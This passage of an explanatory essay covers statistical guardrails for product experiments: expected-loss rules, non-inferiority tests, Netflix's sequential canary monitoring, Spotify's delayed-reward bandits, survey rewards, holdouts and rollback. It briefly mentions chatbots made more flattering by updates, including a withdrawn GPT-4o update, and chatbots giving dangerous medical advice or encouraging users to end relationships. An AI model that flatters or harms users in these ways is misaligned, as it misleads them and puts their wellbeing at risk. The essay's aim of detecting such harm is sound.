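Outside bandits, companies often treat a guardrail as passed if the confidence interval for the change includes zero. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, warn that this makes it easiest to pass when there is least data, because a small test produces a wide interval. The team, from Meta, proposes calculating the expected loss from a launch instead:

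$$\text{expected loss}=s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)-m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the estimated improvement, $s$ is its standard error, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The formula multiplies the chance of a loss by its average size if it occurs.

After 14 days, the 5% test of the assistant has a standard error of 0.67 cases per 10,000 users. If it finds no difference in harm, the expected loss is 0.27 cases per 10,000. An even split has a standard error of 0.27, so the same finding would give an expected loss of 0.11. If the 5% test instead finds the true difference of one extra case, the expected loss is about 1.0. The usual rule would still pass B because z is only 1.5, but a company that had set its limit on expected loss at half a case per 10,000 would block it.

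Alcain and colleagues compared this approach with an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, of which the committee had approved 14 and blocked three. With a suitable threshold, the approach matched all 17 decisions. When they set the threshold for each experiment using only the other 16, it approved all 14 but blocked only two of the three. A simpler rule based on the probability of harm did equally well. The sample is very small, and matching experts' decisions doesn't show that users were better off. The method also blocks more harmless changes when the data are noisy, which encourages teams to run larger tests.

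Another option is a non-inferiority test, in which the company has to show that any harm is smaller than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines such tests. Adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter significance level for each one, because a version has to pass all of them. But it does require larger tests, so that harmless versions don't fail too often by chance. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

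Testing for rare harms can require impractically large trials. To have an 80% chance of ruling out one extra case per 10,000 users when both versions harm 2 in 10,000, a company needs about 247,000 users in each group. If the harm rate and the increase to be ruled out are both 100 times smaller, it needs about 25 million in each group. A small trial can also miss the harm entirely. If version B harms 3 in 10,000 users, there is a 5% chance that a trial giving it to 10,000 people will record no harm.

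Repeated attempts weaken guardrails too. If each test has a 34% chance of catching a harmful change and the team tests three slightly different versions, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse, because teams end up launching versions that passed by luck.

### Monitoring that can stop a release at any time

A company can limit harm by stopping early, but only if its test remains valid when staff check the results continuously. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes such a test, built at Netflix for canary releases, in which a small random group gets new software first.

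In one reported case at Netflix, an update made films slower to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented some devices from playing anything, and the test caught it in about 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

The test compares the whole distribution of waiting times instead of just the average. An update might leave the average unchanged but cause a few very long waits, which matter most to people who already have slow connections.

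*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows how to speed up such tests by adjusting for measurements the company took on each device before the update. If the new version does worse, the company halts the release and restores the old software.

Netflix could detect these faults in seconds because so many people press play. Lindon and colleagues note that their test takes longer when events are infrequent, such as on a rarely used device. In the assistant example, a 5% cap produces only one or two cases of harm a day on version B. The expected evidence would take 24 days to reach the ordinary threshold of about two standard errors, and by then B would have harmed 12 extra people. Continuous monitoring requires a higher threshold. Reaching three standard errors would take 56 days, with 28 extra people harmed. Continuous monitoring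 therefore works best for frequent, immediate faults, and it can't detect harm that nobody reports.

### Giving the bandit a better reward

The safeguards so far all keep the same reward, but a company can instead try to replace it with one closer to the target outcome. A check across arms can rule out the worst candidate rewards, though Lee and colleagues stress that passing it justifies only a live test.

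At the audio service Spotify, the difficulty was delay. The company wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later, but it couldn't wait 60 days to evaluate every new show. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, predict the 60-day result from whatever data have already arrived:

1. The system learns from past shows how listening typically develops over 60 days, and how strongly early days predict later ones.
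2. For a new show, it combines this pattern with the data so far and updates the prediction as more days pass.
3. Thompson sampling uses the prediction and its uncertainty to decide which shows to recommend.

Suppose past shows averaged eight listening days per new listener over 60 days, including three in the first ten, and each extra day in the first ten went with two extra days overall. If a new show averages four days in the first ten, the system predicts about ten in total. If the show has only a few listeners so far, the system keeps its prediction closer to eight.

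Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations based on 200 real shows. A bandit that optimized for listeners returning on the second day kept choosing inferior shows. One that waited for complete results learned nothing for 60 days. The new method did almost as well as a hypothetical bandit that had the 60-day results immediately. But without what it had learned from past shows, it did no better than the bandit that waited.

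Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The control group's system also aimed for 60-day listening but learned only from complete 60-day results. For recently released shows, the new method produced over 50% more listening days per recommendation shown, counted over 60 days. Across all shows the gain was 7%, and slightly fewer people tried a new podcast. The system in this test didn't explore deliberately, so the result supports the prediction method more than the bandit.

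The method relies on the patterns of past shows. If a new kind of show attracts people intensely for a week and then loses them, the system will overrate it until later data correct the prediction. The method also depends on the chosen target, which counts someone who listens compulsively and regrets it as a success, just like someone who has found a favourite programme. Applied to a chatbot, the same method could efficiently identify which version people will still be using in 60 days without detecting whether it harms them.

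Survey answers can get closer to what users think. Since few people answer surveys, a company usually has to train a model to predict everyone else's answers, as Meta did when it ranked videos.

A survey-based reward reflects only the views of the people who respond. Suppose version A satisfies 70% of users and version B 60%, and normally 5% of users answer the survey. If many dissatisfied users of B leave before they see the survey, so that only 1% of B's dissatisfied users answer, B's measured satisfaction is 88%. A's is still 70%, so a bandit would choose B, the worse version.

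Even complete survey responses reflect only what users can judge. In the advice experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering answers more highly, so a bandit optimizing survey scores collected right afterward would have favored flattery. A survey weeks later might capture regret, but the bandit would have to wait for the results or predict them.

### Holdouts and rollback

A holdout keeps some users on the old version for months after a launch, which can reveal slow effects such as the reversal at Facebook. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment" and report that at least seven platforms run some tests of single features for three months or more.

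Holdouts can also reveal gradual decline. In the earlier example, five updates each made a chatbot slightly more flattering. Comparing users on the latest version with a group kept on the original would have shown the full ten-point increase.

People in the holdout miss out on real improvements, and the company has to maintain old software. A holdout also does little to limit exposure. If the assistant's company launches version B and keeps 5% of users on A, it needs about 32 days to reach a z of 2.7 for harm. By then B has harmed about 304 extra people, compared with 23 under the 5% cap. The holdout is faster only because so many more people receive the harmful version. A holdout is therefore most useful after a capped test, for finding effects too slow for that test to detect.

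A company that finds harm needs to be able to restore the old version quickly. In the assistant example, each day of delay after a full launch harms ten more people. The old version must also be worth restoring, and OpenAI's may not have been when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

Some effects remain after the software has changed back. Behaviour stayed altered for months after a serious bug at Microsoft, and X users kept following some accounts after they switched off the ranked feed. If a company has trained a later model on reactions to the bad version, it has to retrain that model as well. Restoring an earlier model also does not help someone who has already followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or ended a relationship with its encouragement.
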